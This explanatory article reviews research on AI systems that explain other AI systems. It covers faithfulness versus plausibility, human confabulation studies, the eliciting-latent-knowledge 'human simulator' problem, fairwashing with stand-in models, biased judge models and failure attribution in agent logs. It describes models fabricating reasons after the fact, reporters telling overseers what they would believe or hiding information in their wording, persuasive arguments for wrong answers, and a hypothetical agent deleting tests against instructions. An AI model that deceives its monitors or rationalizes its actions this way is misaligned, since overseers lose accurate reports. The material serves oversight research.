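# When One AI System Explains Another: Faithful Explanation and Post Hoc Rationalization

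## What does it mean for one AI system to explain another?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and many current models can also run code, search files and send messages. When a model does something unexpected, the people responsible for it want to know why, and they can ask a second model to explain. The second model reads a record of what happened, or measurements taken inside the first, and writes an explanation in ordinary English. The *actor* is the model whose behavior or internal workings need explaining (also called the target or subject model in papers). The *explainer* is the model that writes the explanation, and it may be a copy of the actor or a different model.

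Overseers use models to explain other models mainly because there is too much work for people to do. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a production model has millions of internal features and is used billions of times a day, while carefully analyzing a single prompt can take a lot of human effort. A second model can come closer to keeping up, but someone still has to decide how far to trust its explanations.

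The evidence an explainer receives limits what it can establish. Often it receives only a transcript, which is the log of the user's messages, the actor's replies and the results of any tools the actor used. It then has to infer causes from behavior, as any outside observer would. It may also receive the actor's own account, either the reasoning the actor wrote before answering or its reply to a later "why did you do that?" This account is more evidence, but it too is a model's explanation and may be wrong in the same ways. The explainer may also receive the actor's internals. A *monitor* is a model that reads transcripts and flags or scores the actor's conduct. A *judge* is a model that grades another model's output. A *rationale* is the text in which a monitor, a judge or the actor gives reasons for a verdict or an action.

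A language model processes text through a series of *layers*, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. The *activation* at a given layer and position in the text is the list of numbers that makes up the model's state there. A *neuron* is a single unit of the network that outputs one number, high for some inputs and low for others. Single neurons tend to be hard to interpret. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that reconstructs each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*, and many features match a recognizable concept, entity or grammatical pattern. Features have no names at first, so a person or a model labels each one after examining the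 texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* introduces general readers to a newer kind of explainer, which translates a whole activation directly into English.

Explainers often learn to explain through extra training. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that its outputs become more like them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces responses, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Both methods teach the explainer to produce explanations that resemble the examples or score well, and these may not be true of the actor.

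### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. It is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful is a text generator that researchers attach to a model and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write similar explanations, but nothing in its training requires them to match what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with the stated grounds, and takes those grounds for the program's real ones. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful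 explanation may be the worst possible case in that setting.

When people rate explanations, they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the raters understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was true of it, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would perform better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would not show what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

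The same argument seems to apply when the rater is a judge model. Without other evidence, it can only grade how well the explanation fits the behavior. Scoring an explanation for faithfulness requires *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of what the actor did. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against human-written answer keys because these bring in human ideas of how a model ought to solve the task.

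Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A paragraph of English that describes an enormous calculation loses information, so for some inputs it will not match what the calculation does. If the standard is all or nothing, one such input refutes the method, and Jacovi and Goldberg complained that the field kept producing such refutations. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task (it might be faithful enough for the sentiment of movie reviews but not for question answering), or for a particular region of inputs. They left the exact definition of this measure to the field as an open challenge.

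### Input, representation, cause

An explanation of a model's answer can make claims about the input, the model's internal state, or the cause of the answer, and it can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". An explainer might write that the prompt mentions a city in Texas, which anyone can check against the text. It might write that the model represented Texas internally before it answered. Checking that requires access to the activations. Or it might write that the model answered "Austin" *because* it had first arrived at Texas. The text and the activations are not enough to check this causal claim, since a model can represent a fact that plays no part in its answer.

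To test a causal claim, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, in an experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark. A feature associated with Texas became active before the answer appeared. The researchers suppressed it and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas explanation had been wrong, the swap should not have had that effect. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belonged to a replacement network that imitates the original model, so the test still depends partly on the imitation, although the original model produced the changed answer.

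A single sentence can mix the questions up. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explainer writing that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. A reader can check the claim about the words, but that check doesn't support the claim about softening bad news, though it may well make it seem more credible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, with an explainer that reads activations. They counted only its false statements about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They call such statements *confabulation*, a term with an older use in the study of people.

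### Explanations after the fact in people

In discussing everyday cases, *Stranger than Fiction* uses "confabulation" to mean that a person answers a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive. The question is typically why the person did or believed something. For AI explainers, confabulation means specific content that is false or unsupported, again without intent to deceive. A related idea, *post hoc rationalization*, means an explanation built to fit a known outcome rather than derived from what caused it.

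A striking human case comes from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had treated them by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers connecting the brain's two hemispheres. After the operation, each hemisphere receives images only from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described the key test in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). The right hemisphere saw a snowstorm, the left hemisphere saw a bird's foot, and each had to pick a matching picture. The left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel, and the right hand pointed to a chicken. When the experimenters asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, only the patient's left hemisphere could answer, and it had not seen the snow. The patient immediately replied that the shovel was for cleaning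 out a chicken shed.

This case is unusually close to one AI system explaining another, because the half of the brain that explained the choice had not made it. The explanation also fitted everything that half could see. The experimenters knew it was false only because they had picked the pictures. Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux called the left hemisphere's ability to make up such stories the "interpreter".

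Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people with intact brains do something similar much of the time. In one study they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. In another study 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked for their reasons. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that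 their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that such reasons come from common theories about what causes what, which anybody could apply from outside. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who saw no file, estimated how such facts would influence them. The two groups' estimates were very similar, with correlations between .77 and .99. Both groups were accurate about the applicant's intelligence, where the readers' estimates correlated at .94 with the real effects and the outsiders' at .98. For how much the readers liked her, their estimates correlated at −.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders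 did about as badly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only when it is more accurate than what an observer could infer from a general description of the situation. Even a correct explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider would have guessed the same.

Nisbett and Wilson named several weaknesses in the studies. Position may have been one cause among others, so a shopper who mentioned the knit could have been partly right, and some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. More recent work has also found considerably more self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed on nine attributes. They compared the weight each person claimed to have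 put on each attribute with the weights that best fitted the person's choices. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for movies. A sample of decision scientists had predicted .44 for homes. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did clearly worse than the participants, so the participants' reports count as self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's own criterion.

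The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew from the start that they should attend to how they chose, and the attributes that mattered were in front of them. By contrast, hardly anyone would think of the position of a pair of stockings as a cause of their choice. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that reports would be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

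### A narrator for Frogger

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) set out to build a system that would explain a program's behavior after the fact. The program played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past cars and across floating logs. A literal explanation of one of its choices might be that the action had the highest expected value in its tables, which is of little use to a layperson. So they explained the program's behavior as if a human had been playing, an approach they called AI rationalization. They stated that these explanations need not match the program's real decision process.

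The researchers recorded 12 people who played the game while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of an action and a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, and used its output to train a translation network. The network took the frog's position and the layout of the board before and after a move, along with the move itself, and produced a sentence. On three test maps the sentence matched the right rule of the grammar 69 to 80 percent of the time, against 17 to 20 percent for a baseline that always used the most common rule. A match meant that the sentence suited the situation. The network's input included nothing about how the playing program had valued its options, so two programs that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would have received the same sentence. *Rationalization*'s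 follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), likewise translated the game state and the latest action into words.

Oddly, the Frogger narrator would pass one of the tests for faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg found in use. A method fails that test if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The narrator would always give such models the same explanation, because it works only from their behavior. The test rests on the assumption that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, and Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether that assumption is sound.

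Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 adults to imagine that their survival depended on robots fetching food, and showed them three robots that moved identically. One used the narrator, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The narrating robot received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the reason participants gave most often was that it could explain its actions. One participant wrote that the commentary let them get into the robot's mind.

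## How can an explanation fit the behavior and still be wrong?

The Frogger narrator's explanations suited the game but were, by design, unrelated to how the program chose its moves. An explanation can be wrong in this way even when everyone involved wants the truth. Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans by postcode alone, and the bank gives a second model a file of past decisions to explain. Richer people tend to live in the favored postcodes. Most approved applicants therefore have high incomes and most refused ones have low incomes, so the second model writes that the first decides by income.

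Suppose the two rules give the same verdict on 900 of every 1,000 applicants. Among the other 100, the model refuses people with good incomes in the wrong postcodes and approves people with low incomes in the right ones. The income explanation then predicts 90 percent of ordinary decisions correctly, but it is wrong about all 100 of these people. An auditor who tests it on ten random applicants has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of seeing no errors. A bigger sample will turn up errors, but they may look like exceptions to a good rule.

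This problem is called *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. If income and postcode had been perfectly correlated across applicants, no number of past decisions could have shown which rule the model used. The auditor needs cases where the two rules give different decisions, and can create one by changing only the postcode on a refused application and checking whether the model now approves it.

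Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes the same difficulty when language models explain people's choices. A pattern of choices between gambles might fit loss aversion, a rule of thumb, how people direct their attention, or some mixture. Wang's test is whether a weaker system would score just as well, such as a program that predicts the choice and a narrator that then attaches a reason to it. If it would, the score is evidence of good prediction and narration but does not establish what caused the choice.

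Even a true reason can mislead when several reasons apply. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applied for public housing in the United States. The rules bar anyone who has net assets over $100,000 or owns a suitable home, and the family was ineligible on both grounds. Given the rules and the application, the language model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by the family's assets. That was correct, and it cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

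Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models across seven systems of rules. For refusals with several grounds, 17,859 explanations gave at least one sufficient reason in full, but 37 percent of those cited nothing the applicant could have changed to reverse the decision. Judge models asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, but a strong judge spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The explainers could read the whole policy, which made their job easier than guessing a model's rules from its decisions.

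### Writing reasons for a known answer

An explainer is usually given a transcript that shows what the actor did and asked why the actor did it. It can answer without finding the cause, because it only needs to list considerations that favor the outcome, and most outcomes have some considerations in their favor.

In an early experiment, reported in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for a wrong answer, the second-best option, to each of 500 commonsense multiple-choice questions. People rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. GPT-4's arguments raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's and GPT-3.5-Turbo's raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10, although these increases were also statistically significant. A detector model found selective use of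 evidence in 79 percent of GPT-4's arguments. According to Ajwani and colleagues, such explanations usually present truths selectively and seldom state falsehoods, so checking each sentence for accuracy would miss much of the problem.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The ratings before any argument ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three groups, a wider gap than any of the arguments produced, so the ratings were noisy. Also, the prompt told the models to convince an audience and to write as if no other option were possible, so they were following instructions when they argued one side.

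In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed the second weakness. They showed 14 judge models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, either alone or with an explanation. In one condition, GPT-5.4 mini wrote an ordinary justification of the answer without being told to persuade. In another, it used 41 persuasion techniques.

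| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

When answers came with a justification, the judges became more lenient toward right and wrong answers alike, and on average they got neither clearly better nor clearly worse at telling them apart. Persuasive justifications had no more effect, on average, than ordinary ones. Generic explanation-like text did not make the judges more lenient, so the specific support for the answer seems to matter. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they came with a justification. All 14 judges could check the answers against the picture, whereas a judge that reads an explanation of another model's behavior often has no such way to check the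 claimed cause.

Sometimes the actor settles on an answer before it writes its reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's activations could predict its final answer before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a wrong answer, the model often changed its answer and wrote reasoning to match. Some of that reasoning invented support for the wrong answer, and a considerable share had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

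Researchers can also build post hoc reasons into an experiment for practical convenience. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied populations of agents, mostly groups of 12, all running on the same small language model. Each agent acted as a security monitor and chose whether to escalate or dismiss an alert. The model wrote an action and a one-sentence rationale, but the software drew the recorded action at random, using the probability the model gave to each option. So an agent could write a reason for dismissing the alert and still have "escalate" recorded as its choice.

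Where agents could see each other's rationales, this happened in 27.2 percent of 92,874 decisions by the honest agents (some runs also contained planted adversaries). The software discarded the contradictory rationale. In 11.0 percent of decisions the model then wrote a new one to fit the action drawn, and in 16.2 percent the rationale stayed empty. The new rationales made up about 13 percent of those that other agents received. Magistrali and Shani state that these regenerated rationales are post hoc justifications. They are unusually clear examples because the immediate cause of each choice is known to be a random draw, and the new rationale gave a reason for the result of that draw. Anyone who read only the agents' messages could not have told these rationales from the others.

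The same problem can get into training data. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), researchers gave "teacher" models the correct labels, had them write rationales, and trained other models on the rationales. They checked that these rationales resembled explanations the teachers wrote independently, but only for cases where the teachers had predicted the label correctly, which is where knowing the label should matter least. They also edited the images and found that the evidence cited in the rationales affected the teachers' decisions, but acknowledged that they could not rule out post hoc justification. Wang suggests testing this more directly by withholding the outcome from the explainer or replacing it with the opposite one. If the explainer accounts for the false outcome just as fluently, its account of the true one is weak evidence about the cause.

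### Training on approval

Developers could train an explainer to be accurate by rewarding explanations that people judge to be right, instead of relying on its habits. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard argument for why this might fail.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. The system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. A plan might involve a thief who takes the diamond and puts a fake picture in front of the camera. The forecast would look fine, but to make it correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the trick. So the developers add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether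 the diamond is still on its pedestal. In this report's terms, the reporter is an explainer that can read the actor's internals.

The developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

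In the simple cases, a person watching the footage would believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same rewards. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person. Nobody can label those cases correctly, so training can't include them. If the raters also make mistakes on the simple cases, the human simulator gets a higher reward than the other reporter because it copies those mistakes.

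The loan auditor was better off because they could tell the two rules apart by changing a postcode. But suppose the bank trained its explainer on the approval of raters who can't run the loan model and assume that banks lend by income. The explainer would earn reward for saying "income" whatever the model did, so it would learn what the raters believe about banks.

Christiano and colleagues examined possible remedies through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case in which it could fail. To get better labels, the builder could have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick that people could think of. This reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could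 teach the people doing the labeling more, but the predictor might learn such facts from data far more easily than people and their assistants could work them out.

The builder can also penalize complexity. This might favor the direct translator, which needs only a definition of each concept, while the human simulator seems to need a whole model of how a person reasons. The breaker replies that translation gets harder as the predictor grows, while modeling a person does not. Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that some training set would make this penalty work.

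In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes, and counterexamples to each main family of proposals. One family would penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. For example, if a thief puts up a screen a little faster each time, at some point it goes up between two camera frames, and the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor whose own representation jumps, such as one that stores the world as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect. Other prize-winning proposals would reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, most commonly to guess the predictor's activations (natural language autoencoders use a reward of this kind). A reporter could earn that reward by hiding information in its choice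 of words or in the details it makes up.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so a counterexample in this game only has to be possible. They wrote that it was not obvious which reporter training would produce. The argument therefore doesn't estimate how often real explainers turn into human simulators, but it does show that good scores on checkable cases can't establish whether an explainer is one. A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model on evaluations made under oversight of varying quality, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. Because no evaluator in the training data is ideal, the method seems to depend on the model extrapolating toward the truth, when it might instead extrapolate toward what a merely more observant person would conclude.

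### Choosing a flattering stand-in

A common way to explain a complicated model is to train a simple one to imitate it and present the simple one as the explanation. Usually many simple models imitate the original about equally well, so whoever picks one can do so for reasons other than how well it imitates the original. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example close to the loan case. A bank that favors one demographic group could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to that group. It could instead say that they would have got it with twice the income, which could be true but would hide the discrimination.

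Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this systematically. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Their scenario is a company with an unfair model that has to explain itself to the people affected. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of favorable predictions, so 0.13 means a gap of 13 percentage points. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches through short lists of if-then rules for those with the lowest value of

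(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

*Disagreement* is the share of people on whom the list and the original model differ. When β is zero, the search favors only short lists that imitate the model accurately. As β rises, the search gives up some accuracy to find lists that look fairer. The researchers ran the search with several values of β and kept 50 lists from each run. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the original model, they chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

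| | Income prediction | Reoffending prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the original model | 0.13 (by gender) | 0.17 (by race) |
| Unfairness of the stand-in | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement between the two | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of gender or race, original and stand-in | 2nd, last | 5th, 13th |

The income result is almost exactly like the loan example: the stand-in matches nine decisions in ten and leaves out the embarrassing factor. The reoffending result is much less impressive, since the stand-in gets one decision in four wrong. Single decisions were easier to explain. For the income data, Aïvodji and colleagues took every woman with an unfavorable prediction whose closest matches in the data showed a gap above 0.05. For each woman, the search found a rule list that gave her the same result and showed no unfairness among those matches.

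Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested whether such stand-ins hold up on people they were not built for. On four datasets, they built stand-ins that were less than half as unfair as the original models but still agreed with those models on more than 92, 96, 81 and 90 percent of cases. The balance between agreement and apparent fairness was similar on new people, so a second sample would expose only a minority of the manipulated explanations. The stand-ins also carried over to other models. In one case, a stand-in for a neural network agreed with it 95 percent of the time and with three other kinds of model 94, 95 and 93 percent of the time. An explanation that fits four different models about equally well can't reveal much about how any one of them works.

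Outside information helps somewhat. *Fairwashing* can also mean altering a model's answers during an audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests a method that compares those answers with a second source of data. The method detected one technique 57 percent of the time and another 80 percent.

The 2021 study also suggests measuring how much unfairness a dishonest company could hide by choosing among models that fit nearly equally well. Researchers call the set of such models a *Rashomon set*, and the measure is the range of unfairness within it. That range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, which is consistent with the income model being easier to fairwash. Deliberate fairwashing requires someone to add the unfairness term to the search. An explainer that has learned from its raters to prefer respectable reasons could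 make the same choice without anyone at the company intending it.

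## What happens when a model explains an agent from its transcript?

Many explainers see only text and must infer causes from it. Monitors and judges usually work this way. So do failure analysts, which look for the step that made a task fail, and summarizers, which shorten the record for people to read. The actor is often an *agent*, a model that acts through tools, sometimes over many steps.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to leave the tests untouched, but the agent deletes a folder of failing tests. A monitor correctly flags the run. The monitor writes that the agent deleted the tests to hide its errors, and gives the user's request as its reason for flagging the run. Both the claim about the agent's reason and the claim about the monitor's own reason could be false. The agent may have mistaken the folder for leftovers from an earlier build, and the monitor may flag any log that contains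 a delete command, whatever the user asked for.

Scoring the monitor's flags against known misconduct would not reveal either mistake. Someone could check the claim about the agent by rerunning the agent with passing tests to see whether it still deletes them. Removing the user's instruction from the log, and seeing whether the monitor still flags the agent, would test the claim about the monitor. Developers may train the agent against deception if they wrongly believe it was hiding errors, when a clearer folder name would have been enough. And if they wrongly believe that the monitor takes the user's instructions into account, they will expect it to catch an agent that breaks those instructions without deleting anything.

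### Labels that change a judge's verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested language models' claims about their own verdicts as judges. The five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained the choice in two to four sentences. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

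The researchers changed only the labels on the summaries. The standard labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older kind of program that copies sentences from the document. In other conditions, the researchers swapped these labels, replaced them with a credible-looking badge that carried no information, or removed them. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 under an ordinary prompt.

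| Judge | No labels | Standard labels | Swapped labels | Empty badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, although the texts were the same. But swapping the labels didn't reverse the judges' choices, as it should have if they were simply choosing whichever summary was labeled as a language model's. In another condition, the judges gave a verdict after seeing the swapped labels, then saw the standard ones and changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time. Mistral and Zephyr had picked summary 1 every time under swapped labels, so when they changed their verdicts, they moved away from the summary now labeled as a language model's. Perhaps the judges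 responded more to being corrected than to the content of the correction.

Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether a judge's reasons changed when its verdict stayed the same. They compared the explanations the judge gave with and without labels, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their drift score is half of one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1. They report drift of 0.75 to 0.81, but these figures are probably unreliable. They would require a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is hard to believe for two short explanations of the same choice, and the same measure never exceeds 0.28 in the paper's other experiments.

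Another measure is the share of explanations that are closer to a description of the label the condition favored than to a description of the other label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and 0.10 or less for the other three judges. All of these are below 0.5, the share expected if explanations were closer to each description equally often. The evidence that labels shifted the verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the reasons followed the labels.

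Two tests of style in the study give better evidence that judges' reasons can follow irrelevant features. In one, the researchers padded a summary with redundant text. In the other, they made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. They suspected that judges would reward the padding and call it detail, or reward the tone and call it precision. Under the ordinary prompt, 30 to 55 percent of explanations matched the padding cue and 48 to 67 percent matched the confidence cue.

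Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It then scored each summary using only those notes, which it could no longer edit, before giving a verdict. With this second method, judges revised only 5 to 22 percent of verdicts after seeing the corrected labels, and 15 to 26 percent of explanations matched the padding cue. The list of criteria alone did worse than the ordinary prompt on padded summaries, with 48 to 70 percent of explanations matching the cue, possibly because the criteria gave the judge more ways to praise the padding.

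Proof-Before-Preference worked largely by producing ties. Judges using it declared a tie on 82 to 94 percent of pairs, with or without labels. They never declared one under the ordinary prompt, although it also allowed ties. Ties were usually correct here, but a monitor that has to flag a run or let it pass can't declare a tie. Writing the evidence first also doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on the evidence, since a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything.

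The paper's stated limitations are that it covers only summarization and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. The paper also treats stability under irrelevant changes as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, because a judge that always gave the same false reason would be stable too.

### Finding the step that broke a task

Failure analysts make the other kind of claim, about why the actor did what it did. Many agent systems divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a web browser and a programmer, and when the system gives a wrong answer, its developers need to know which part to fix. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example. A browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. The error began at step 16, when the assistant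 left out a table entry that it needed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for this problem with 184 failures from 127 systems. Most of the logs have at most 10 steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each task. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. A *decisive error* is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a log has several, the earliest is the right answer.

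GPT-4o read the logs in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 percent right, and going step by step was best for naming the step where the mistake happened, with 14.2 percent right. Random guessing, averaged over the short and long logs in the same way, would get about 21 percent of the agents and 12 percent of the steps right, so GPT-4o was better than chance at naming the agent but hardly better at naming the step.

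The methods' mistakes partly canceled out over many logs. On the long logs, all three methods correctly identified the browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A method that is often wrong about individual failures may therefore still help developers decide which agent to improve first.

Newer results are much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, still used GPT-4o but gave it a procedure. The procedure identifies which earlier steps each step drew information from, traces errors backward from the final answer, looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress, and selects up to four possible causes. GPT-4o then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure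 Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models.

| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best GPT-4o method without the task's answer, Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o with a procedure, Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
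| Best directly prompted model, Zheng and colleagues | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The last row shows the best model's score in each column: Claude Opus 5 for agents, GPT-5.6 Terra for steps in short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 for steps in long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. The best models name the wrong step in nearly half of the short logs and about six in ten of the long ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 percent of the long logs but the right step in only 35.7 percent, so in nearly half of the long logs it blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

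An analyst can also name the right step but misdescribe what went wrong there. Zhang and colleagues' annotators wrote down a reason for every failure, but the dataset's accuracy scores don't use those reasons. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) scored how well failures were classified by type, on another dataset. A plain judge classified 18 to 21 percent of failures correctly, and a method that broke the analysis into structured parts raised this to 42 to 46 percent.

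High scores also need checking, because a judge could do well on some test sets without understanding the logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 96 percent of the time. Most of the failures in that set were omissions, which are labeled at the step where the agent gave up.

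Zheng and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, to identify the failing step from the activations of small judge models as those models processed the logs. On short logs, the probes found the right step 37 to 48 percent of the time, while the same models' written answers reached at most 24 percent. The researchers conclude that the judges' activations contain information about the failure that their answers leave out. If so, a judge's written diagnosis can conflict with the information in its activations. But the probes, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labeled examples, so they may have picked up where the labeled step tends to fall in these logs.

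The researchers then tried to connect the two inside the model. They found attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that focused on the failing step, and used them to steer the heads that most influenced the written answer. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short logs from 14 to 30 percent. The result is some evidence that the information was usable, although the researchers again needed labeled examples to choose the heads.

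### Stopping at the first plausible cause

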